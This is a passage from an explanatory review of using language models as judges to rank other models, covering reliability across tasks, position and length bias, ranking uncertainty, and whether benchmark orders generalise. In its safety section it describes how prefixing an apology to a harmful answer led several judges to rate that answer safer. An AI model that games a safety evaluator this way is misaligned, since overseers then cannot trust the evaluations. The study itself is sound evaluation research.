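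Xu, Tan and colleagues applied this method to early Chatbot Arena data with ten judges. GPT-4 ranked third when the judges had equal weight and first when they were weighted. For the top 20 models, weighting the judges raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. The remaining difference is no larger than if three pairs of neighbouring models had swapped places. But the method did not establish whether GPT-4 was better than Claude-v1, because their strengths in the weighted ranking were 0.728 and 0.725, with margins of error of about 0.21.

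A high gamma means that a judge's verdicts fit the ranking that emerges from all the judges, not that the verdicts are correct. If most judges on a panel share a preference, a judge without it may get less weight. The formula also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and it has no term for a judge that favours one family of models.

Weighting the judges in Kohli's panel barely improved its accuracy. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights, accuracy on MNLI rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

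### Including doubt about the judge

The usual margin of error for a ranking accounts for the limited number of questions but not for the judge's mistakes. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines when a ranking can be right despite those mistakes.

The simplest case is a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time gets a score of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60%, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 55%. The judge's mistakes halve the gap between the models but don't change their order. The order stays the same with any judge that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, as long as those two rates are the same for every model.

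Self-preference breaks that condition. If the judge accepts 45% of the second model's wrong answers because the two are related, that model scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 45% = 62.5% and ranks above the better model.

With three or more grades, the true order can be impossible to recover even if the judge treats all models alike and the number of questions is unlimited. Suppose the judge gives two models these grades:

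| Grade | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |

The judge's grades for models A and B both average 2. If the judge wrongly gives a 2 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 3, A's true average is 2.13 and B's is 2.07. If it instead gives a 2 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 1, A's true average is 1.87 and B's is 1.93, so B is better. The judge's grades are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which model is better. Benchmarks that grade from 1 to 10, like MT-Bench, have the same problem, although it matters less when the models are far apart.

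Vossler and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian method, starting with a range of plausible error rates for each judge instead of a single value. They let those rates differ between ranked models and leave out verdicts on a judge's own answers. They then find which combinations of error rates and model abilities fit the verdicts, which gives a range of possible ranks for each model.

The method was tested on five benchmarks with a reference ranking for comparison. A 95% range should contain the reference rank about 95% of the time. The table compares the method with the bootstrap, which accounts only for the choice of questions.

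| Benchmark | Bayesian ranges that contain the reference rank | Bootstrap ranges that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 92% | 73% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 100% | 100% |

The Bayesian ranges did better mainly because they were wider, while the order improved less. On GPQA, the Bayesian ranking's correlation with the reference was 0.916, compared with 0.922 for averaging the judges' scores. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.940, compared with 0.884. For Omni-MATH, the reference ranking came from a model judge that had seen the solutions, so it may contain errors too.

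The method can also show whether a ranking depends on the assumption that the judge treats all models alike. When Vossler and colleagues relaxed that assumption, the rankings on GPQA, SummEval and MT-Bench hardly changed, and their correlations with the original rankings stayed above 0.95. The correlation was lower on Omni-MATH (0.86) and MMLU-Pro (0.77).

Han and Kim suggest a more direct remedy, which is to collect a few human votes and use them to find a judge that agrees with people on the task. In 15 of their 23 pairs, 25 votes were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably.

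## Whether a judge that is accurate on one task is accurate on another

A judge that usually picks the chat answer people prefer may still be bad at marking mathematics. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust, but those labels record different things on different tasks. Chat labels record which answer somebody liked, mathematics labels record which answer is right, safety labels record which answer could do harm, and poetry labels mostly record a reader's taste. A judge can do well on chat by rewarding clear, thorough answers, but rewarding the same qualities on other tasks could lead it to accept a neatly explained wrong proof or a thorough reply to a request for help with a crime.

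Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study of chat answers largely neglected safety, and that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts therefore doesn't show which of these three qualities it judged well.

### Human ratings from 20 datasets

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to reproduce the human ratings in JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items in all. They gave the models the instructions written for the human raters when these were available. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human labels for GPT-4o and two open-weight judges.

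| What the judge had to decide | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The same, with answers designed to mislead | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Whether a summary fits its source | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Whether the steps of an arithmetic solution are sound | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
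| Whether a medical exchange is safe | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Average over all datasets with categories | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o's agreement with people ranges from very good to worse than chance, depending on the task. Agreement on safety tasks is low partly because judges often refused to rate an item or wrote an explanation instead, and the researchers replaced those replies with random ratings, which pulls kappa towards zero. People also barely agree with each other about the chatbot conversations, where a single rater's kappa with the combined human rating was only 0.27. But disagreement among people can't explain all of the variation, because in one set of ordinary conversations single raters reached a kappa of 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.05.

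Agreement also varied within a task. For English-to-German translations, Spearman's correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's was 0.63 on a dataset from 2020 and 0.22 on one from 2023. Reliability can also depend on which quality of a text the judge grades. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much trivial edits to the judge's prompt, such as typos and extra line breaks, changed the precision of its grades. With news summaries, GPT-4o stayed within the paper's limit for this change when grading relevance but not coherence, and Gemini 2.5 did the reverse.

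Bavaresco and colleagues compared eight qualities across datasets. How engaging a text is probably comes closest to what a reader wants from a story, and every judge's ratings of that quality correlated only weakly with people's. The judges also agreed with people more about human-written text than about model-written text. This is a concern for rankings, which consist entirely of model-written answers, although the two kinds of text came from different tasks.

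The gap between commercial and open-weight judges was small. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had the same average kappa, and on datasets with graded scores their average correlations with human scores were 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Llama. Both open-weight judges in the table beat GPT-4o at rating summaries on one well-known dataset. A judge's accuracy depended more on the task than on whether its weights were public.

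### Answers that are right or wrong

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that human preferences are a poor standard for hard questions, because raters who are short of time may choose the longer or more plausible answer. Their benchmark, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH, uses only questions with a checkable solution. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and when some answers were right and others wrong, the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers in a pair have much the same style because the same model wrote them. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

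Each judge sees a pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right answer at least once and never picks the wrong one. A judge that picked at random each time would score 25%, and one that picked at random the first time and then kept the same answer would score 50%.

The researchers had models solve the same questions themselves to check whether models are good judges of tasks they can do well.

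| Model | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

All three models were better at judging mathematics than at doing it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors are easier to spot in mathematics than in code. With only 42 coding pairs, the percentages are imprecise, but Gemini's drop from 64% to 26% is too large to be sampling error. Models that reason before replying did much better. At its highest reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini judged every coding pair correctly, but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs.

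A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged 64.3% of pairs of right and wrong answers written by GPT-4o, but only 44.8% of pairs it had written itself. A model that gets an answer wrong will often make the same mistake when judging it.

### The same 21 judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench's human votes, on JudgeBench, and on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with the better answer already marked. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The table gives kappa and, in brackets, rank for seven of the judges.

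| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8th) | 0.309 (18th) | 0.745 (18th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
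| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.376 (21st) | 0.372 (16th) | 0.798 (15th) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three every time. Claude Opus 4.6 was fourth on RewardBench in the paper's table, with a kappa about 0.001 below third place, although the paper's text also places it in the top three every time.

Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges lie within 13.5 points of kappa (counting 0.01 as a point), so neighbours are on average only 0.7 points apart. On JudgeBench they spread over 60.4 points, or 3 points between neighbours. Llama's fifth place on MT-Bench is only 3.5 points above MiniMax's seventeenth. If chance agreement is about one third, the standard error of Llama's kappa over 2,391 comparisons is roughly

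√(0.64 × 0.36 / 2,391) / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.015,

which gives a margin of about 3 points either way. That range takes in every judge from 2nd to 14th. Because all the judges saw the same comparisons, a direct test between two of them would be more precise, but fifth place still means little here. JudgeBench has far fewer pairs, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 10 points, yet that range covers only 16th to 21st place.

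Llama's weakness on JudgeBench is real, even if its strength on MT-Bench was partly luck. On MT-Bench, Llama matched 84.1% of the human choices and Claude Opus matched 84.8%, so anyone who had validated both only there would have chosen Llama because it is cheaper. On JudgeBench, Llama matched 66.4% of the correct answers and Claude Opus matched 95.6%.

A judge's accuracy does sometimes carry over. Spearman's correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and either of them. The MT-Bench correlations are probably lower because its votes are too noisy to separate good judges. Its experts often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge can score. GPT-4 had already scored 85% in 2023 with ties excluded, and the best of the 2026 judges scored 85.1% on a similar measure.

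GPT-4o ranked 18th on both JudgeBench and RewardBench, so having written JudgeBench's pairs can't be the main reason for its rank there. Norman and colleagues describe JudgeBench as including creative writing, but it has no such category, and their results provide little evidence about judging stories or poems.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511, a gap of 33.8 points. The gap was as large as 41.3 points for the other judges. Norman and colleagues attribute these gaps to agreement by chance.

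The two figures don't appear to cover the same items, however. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that the human rater called a tie, while the paper describes kappa in terms of three labels (A, B or tie) with a chance level of about one third. Correcting 84.9% for that level of chance gives

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77,

well above 0.511. To get from 84.9% down to 0.511 by chance correction alone, chance agreement would have to be 69%, which would require both raters to pick the same side about 81% of the time. That contradicts the balanced labels the paper describes.

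If chance agreement is one-third, a kappa of 0.511 means that the judge and the human agreed on about 67% of all items. Including ties therefore accounts for roughly 17 of the 34 points, and correcting for chance accounts for the rest. These are estimates, since the true chance level depends on how often the judge and the human used each label. They are consistent with the similar fall in GPT-4's agreement with experts when Zheng and colleagues included ties in 2023.

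Ties reduce agreement with humans so much because model judges seldom declare them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. A judge that declares so few ties will disagree with nearly every human tie, however well it picks winners.

Every pair in JudgeBench and RewardBench has a better answer, so chance agreement is about one half and kappa is about 2 × raw agreement − 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% raw agreement on RewardBench, this formula predicts a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898, so chance explains most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa there. Under the formula, this gap equals the judge's error rate, so it is smaller on RewardBench mainly because judges make fewer errors there.

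### Length and position

For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 on MT-Bench. By this measure, length hardly predicted which answer won.

The measure can't separate length from quality, though. If the longer answers in a benchmark were slightly worse, a judge that favoured length could still show a correlation near zero. Norman and colleagues also used one set of instructions and turned off or limited the judges' reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the bias towards length has gone.

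A better test is to make an answer longer without improving it. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. This supports the idea that stronger judges are less likely to reward padding, though AlpacaEval's results with requests for detail show that a judge that doesn't reward repetition can still reward length.

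Position bias also varied by task. Swapping the order of the answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. For Claude Opus 4.6, it changed 3.8% and 2.2%. A swap test needs no human labels, so it is an easy way to get an early sign that a judge may be unreliable on a new task.

A judge can give consistent results when rerun and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench (0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it also had the strongest position bias, favouring one side about 69% of the time.

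### Judging safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether 11 judges could tell which of two answers was safer. The test used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse, with labels from trained safety specialists. The researchers then added superficial features to the answers. In one case, they put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of ten model-written posts claiming that aircraft trails are a secret spraying programme, which made the answer no safer because it still contained the posts.

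For the "apology preference" below, the judge compares each answer with a copy that starts with an apology. The preference is the share of copies the judge called safer minus the share of originals it called safer, and should be zero. The last column shows how much a model's win rate against another model changed when an apology was added to the first model's answers.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology preference | Change in win rate |
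|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 points |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 point |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 points |

Command R Plus and Command R agreed with people least, but Command R Plus was the hardest to fool with an apology. (Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command models.) A judge can agree with people on a validation set and still be easy to fool this way. If 80% of the safe answers in the set contain an apology and few of the unsafe ones do, a judge that only looks for apologies will label most answers correctly. But it will wrongly mark an answer as safe when a model apologises and then complies with a harmful request.

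Longer wording moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, which fits the small length effect on MT-Bench. Changing the order of the answers moved win rates by up to 29 points when Claude 3 Haiku was the judge.

Judges' accuracy also varies within safety. No judge reached 60% agreement with the specialists on the self-harm pairs, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. These judges date from 2024, but *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) still found judges unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with overt harms such as violence. A violent passage is often recognisable from its words, whereas bad financial advice may read just like good advice.

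### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

If a judge's accuracy on one task doesn't carry over to others, it has to be checked on each new task, and it isn't obvious what score is good enough. A kappa of 0.5 may be poor on a task where people agree closely and excellent on one where they don't. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with individual human raters instead of with a fixed threshold.

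The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person, say Anna.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or Anna is closer to the remaining people's labels. If they are equally close, both get credit.
3. Calculate the share of items on which each gets credit, and subtract an allowance, ε, from Anna's share, because a human rater costs more.
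4. If the judge's share is significantly higher than Anna's reduced share, the judge beats Anna.
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer on 20 of 100 items, Anna is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge gets credit on 75% and Anna on 80%. The recommended allowance, ε, is 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With 0.2, Anna's share drops to 60% and the judge beats her (p ≈ 0.01 before the correction). With 0.1, her share drops to 70%, and the judge's five-point lead on 100 items is not significant. The choice of ε can therefore decide the outcome, which reflects how much the researcher values a human rater as much as how good the judge is.

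Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten datasets. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o passed on six of the ten. It passed at assessing emotional support for queer teenagers but failed at scoring images of skin lesions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had the opposite results. On the lesions, every model could replace a person for questions about colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

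No model passed the test on MT-Bench, the dataset that did most to establish model judges. Failing doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person, because a judge also fails when there is too little evidence in its favor. MT-Bench's sample had three experts and only about two labels per item, so leaving one expert out usually left a single opinion to compare with the judge's. No model passed on a set of summaries at first either, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed after the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt.

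*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every item, which many datasets can't meet. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures agreement within each set of three. The test repeats this many times on resampled items, and the judge passes if there is good evidence that it raises disagreement by no more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to at most 0.44.

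Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each judge raised this to 95 (47%), though picking the best method afterwards also makes it more likely that a judge passes by chance. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the dataset. About 100 items were often enough to tell whether a judge would pass, which is much less work than building a benchmark around the wrong judge.

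Both tests measure the judge against human raters, so careless raters make them easier to pass. On hard mathematics, a judge could pass by making the same mistakes as the raters, so known solutions are a better check there. Neither test alters the answers, so a judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety could still pass if the safe answers in the sample happen to contain apologies.

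## Whether the order of models carries over to other tasks

Even if the judge made no mistakes, a ranking from one set of questions might not hold for another. One model may be better at coding and another at writing letters. An overall score averages over these tasks, so it depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes.

### How the mix of questions affects the order

Suppose a judge compares two models with the same baseline, with these invented win rates:

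| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 50% |
| Everything else | 45% | 55% |
| Overall, with 20% coding | 50% | 54% |
| Overall, with 60% coding | 60% | 52% |

With 20% coding questions, A's overall win rate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50%, and B leads by four points. With 60% coding questions, A leads by eight. If s is the share of coding questions, A's lead in percentage points is

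20s − 10(1 − s) = 30s − 10,

so the models swap places when a third of the questions are about coding. Real benchmarks differ by at least this much. Coding makes up one question in eight on MT-Bench, but about half of the 500 difficult prompts in the second version of Arena-Hard.

A model that leads in every category also leads under any mix of them, as GPT-4 did over GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench in 2023. Today's best models are less consistent across categories. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. These gaps are small. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166,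 two points more than Lee did.

The mix of prompts on Arena changes over time because visitors ask whatever they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common. Of the 243 public models in the study, 205 had almost stopped receiving votes, so their scores reflect the questions of an earlier period. GPT-4's 308th place on the current list probably reflects older questions too.

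In a simulation in the same paper, four invented models competed mostly on one task and then mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D dropped out halfway, its early losses still counted but it had no chance to win on the second task, and the final order of the four models changed. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often.

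### Questions that resemble each other

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that the relevant prompts differ from one use to the next, whereas a plain average treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample of real use. They also find that models' results on different prompts are correlated, partly because some prompts have similar meanings and partly because models tend to fail at the same points. Accounting for these correlations can change the rankings on major benchmarks.

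For example, suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions are versions of one logic puzzle. Model A solves all 20 and model B solves none. On the other 80 questions, A gets 40 right and B gets 50. A leads 60 to 50 if every question counts equally, but B leads 50 to 41 if the 20 puzzle versions count as one question.

Similar prompts also make the margin of error look too small. Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each of 250 topics. If a model's results on the two prompts in a topic had a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts would carry only as much information as about 333 unrelated ones (500 / 1.5). The true margin of error would be about a fifth wider than the usual calculation gives.

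### Comparing judge-based scores with tests that have right answers

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether judge-based rankings carry over. It compares the scores of eight leading models on Arena-Hard, on Arena, and on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The table gives Pearson's correlation, which is like Spearman's but uses scores instead of ranks.

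| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two tests with known answers rank models similarly, and Arena-Hard's ranking is closer to that of Arena's voters than to either of theirs. But the voters' ranking doesn't match the known-answer tests very well either, so part of the mismatch between Arena-Hard and those tests comes from what people like in a chat answer, not from using a model as the judge.

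Eight models are also too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40, and from 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81. These results alone can't rule out that Arena-Hard matches HELM as well as it matches Arena.

Feuer and colleagues then assembled a larger test, SOS-Bench, from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers and about 152,000 questions in all. They used it to score versions of an open-weight Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The names in the table refer to the training data, and "tuned" means that a version was trained further on pairs of better and worse answers.

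| Version | Knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, tuned | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| UltraChat, tuned | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Tulu, tuned | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |

The model that came last on Arena-Hard scored highest on the knowledge tests. Of the 15 pairs that the six models form, Arena-Hard orders 11 differently from the knowledge tests (Kendall's tau = −0.47), 12 differently from the instruction tests (−0.60) and 9 differently from the safety tests (−0.20).

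These negative correlations would not hold for models in general. All six versions started from the same model, so their knowledge scores lie within about four points of each other, and the instruction scores have margins of about 3.5 points. Adding much stronger and much weaker models would probably make the correlation positive. But developers often use Arena-Hard to choose between versions as similar as these, and here they would have picked one of the least knowledgeable versions if they had chosen the one with the highest score.

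### Which qualities the judge rewarded

To find out why the scores diverged, Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge stated a preference on each of five qualities as well as overall. The table shows how closely models' scores for each quality followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Quality | Correlation with the overall score |
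|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style and completeness more weight than the other qualities. The correlations with the overall score don't prove this, because a judge may choose a winner first and then rate its style higher. Correctness also correlated fairly closely with the overall score. Most models had nearly the same safety score, which left little variation to correlate with the overall score.

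Their next experiment is more informative because it altered the answers. They made the same kind of change to every answer from the top-scoring model, the tuned Magpie version, and GPT-4o mini then judged the results.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score | What a score of 40 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% | 36.8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 34.8 |
| Text as short as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
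| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% | 1.6 |

A rude but accurate model would therefore score far below a polite one that gets an important fact wrong in every answer. However, the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error changed only one fact, and a small judge like GPT-4o mini may have missed the error rather than noticed it and given it little weight. Shortening an answer can also remove explanations that readers want. In Hu and colleagues' study of AlpacaEval, people disliked concise answers too.

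When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's technical prompts with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of models hardly changed. They suspect this is because the judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject, as would happen if the judge rewarded the same writing style everywhere. The order of models would then carry over to new topics without showing which model knows more about them. Another possible explanation is that the better models are better at both programming and history.

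### What later work adds

An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* supports the finding that judge-based scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. The researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-weight Cohere model on equal amounts of data, but varied the share that came from Arena conversations. GPT-4o then judged their answers to Arena-Hard's prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

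| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. The researchers see a risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test. But the gain may be real for people who ask questions like those Arena's visitors ask. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model explains something or writes an email, so it could miss an improvement in either.

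Later work gives weaker support to the claim that judges put style above correctness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites the claim as evidence that judges weigh criteria unevenly, but it is a position paper and doesn't test the claim with a new experiment. The judges that Feuer and colleagues used are also old. In 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in nearly all of JudgeBench's pairs, where both answers have much the same style. A current judge would probably mark down factual errors more than GPT-4o mini did, at least when it can work out the answer itself. But JudgeBench doesn't show whether the same judge would still pick the right answer if the wrong one were more attractive.

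### Marketing ideas judged by people in marketing

Creative work has no right answers, so the natural standard is the opinion of people who do it for a living. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, recruited 678 people from advertising, marketing and strategy to compare the work of 16 models for 100 brands. The models wrote an insight of under 10 words, a campaign idea of under 50 words, or a "wild idea" meant to provoke discussion. The participants made 11,012 comparisons without knowing which models they were comparing.

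Three judges then compared the same pairs in both orders, each under three sets of instructions. One set favoured clear strategy, one favoured surprise, and one favoured a balance of creativity and craft. The table gives the range, across the three sets, of Spearman's correlation between the judges' ranking of the models and the human ranking.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
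|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.24–0.48 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.24–0.32 |
| Wild ideas | 0.60–0.63 | 0.41–0.57 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Insights | 0.31–0.33 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.04–0.14 |

Bhat and colleagues describe the correlations as typically 0.35 or lower. That is true of 16 of the 27 results, but the highest are well above 0.35. Judges agreed with people most on wild ideas, with a correlation of 0.63. A correlation of that size still leaves many models in the wrong position in the ranking.

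The human ranking is itself uncertain, because people rated the models as nearly level. The first model would beat the last in only about 61% of comparisons, which corresponds to about 78 points on Arena's scale. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each model had about 460 for each task, which gives its win rate a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.25 / 460) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

Across all tasks, win rates against an average model ranged only from about 43% to 54%. The margins of error were wide enough that many places in the human ranking could be due to chance, and even a perfect judge would not have reproduced them all.

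Claude's ranking was closer to the human one than Gemini's in eight of the nine combinations of task and instructions. Noise in the votes doesn't explain why some judges did better than others, since all of them were compared with the same votes. The judges often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while people placed it near the middle. Both the judges and people usually placed GPT-3.5 near the bottom.

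People also disagreed, with participants in the United States preferring o3 and those in Australia and the United Kingdom preferring DeepSeek Chat. The best model also depended on the task. DeepSeek Chat led for ideas, GPT-4o for insights and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for wild ideas, all by small margins.

Bhat and colleagues also gave the models more conventional creativity tests, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Originality in listing uses had a correlation of 0.33 with the marketing professionals' ranking. The correlation was 0.20 for short stories and 0.13 for exploring imaginary situations, such as rain that falls upward. Both the task and the rater differ in this comparison, so either could explain the weak match.

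### What a high correlation with Arena can show

The best argument that judge-based rankings generalise is that they closely match those from Arena, where people ask about anything they like. AlpacaEval's length-corrected rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Arena's over 38 models. A judge that rewarded something users don't care about probably wouldn't match their rankings so closely.

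A correlation that high can still hide disorder among the best models. For n models without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Suppose a benchmark lists the top five of 38 models in reverse order and ranks the other 33 correctly. The five differences in rank are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares add up to 40. The rank correlation is 1 − 240 / 54,834, or 0.996, which is higher than AlpacaEval's. For the top five alone, it is −1. The weak models raise the overall correlation because nearly any method ranks them below the strong ones.

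Results for narrower groups of models fit this pattern. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a correlation of 0.986 between Arena-Hard and Arena, but the correlation was 0.81 for Feuer and colleagues' eight leading models. Han and Kim compared five judges with voters on nine models and found a median tau of 0.67. These studies also used different models and judges, so the narrower range of models may not explain the whole difference.

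A match with Arena is also weak evidence about tasks that are rare there. Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out most work with long documents, and many of its visitors are software developers. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, so its correlation with Arena mainly shows that a judge can stand in for Arena's voters on the kind of questions they ask.

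Chehbouni and colleagues argue more broadly that a correlation with human ratings is good evidence only if the ratings measure the right thing. Their example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated five at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Studies that used SummEval to validate model judges had the judges grade summaries one at a time or in pairs, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and not all the studies used the original definition of fluency. A high correlation under these conditions doesn't show which quality the judges and the human raters agree about.

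### The dispute over Arena

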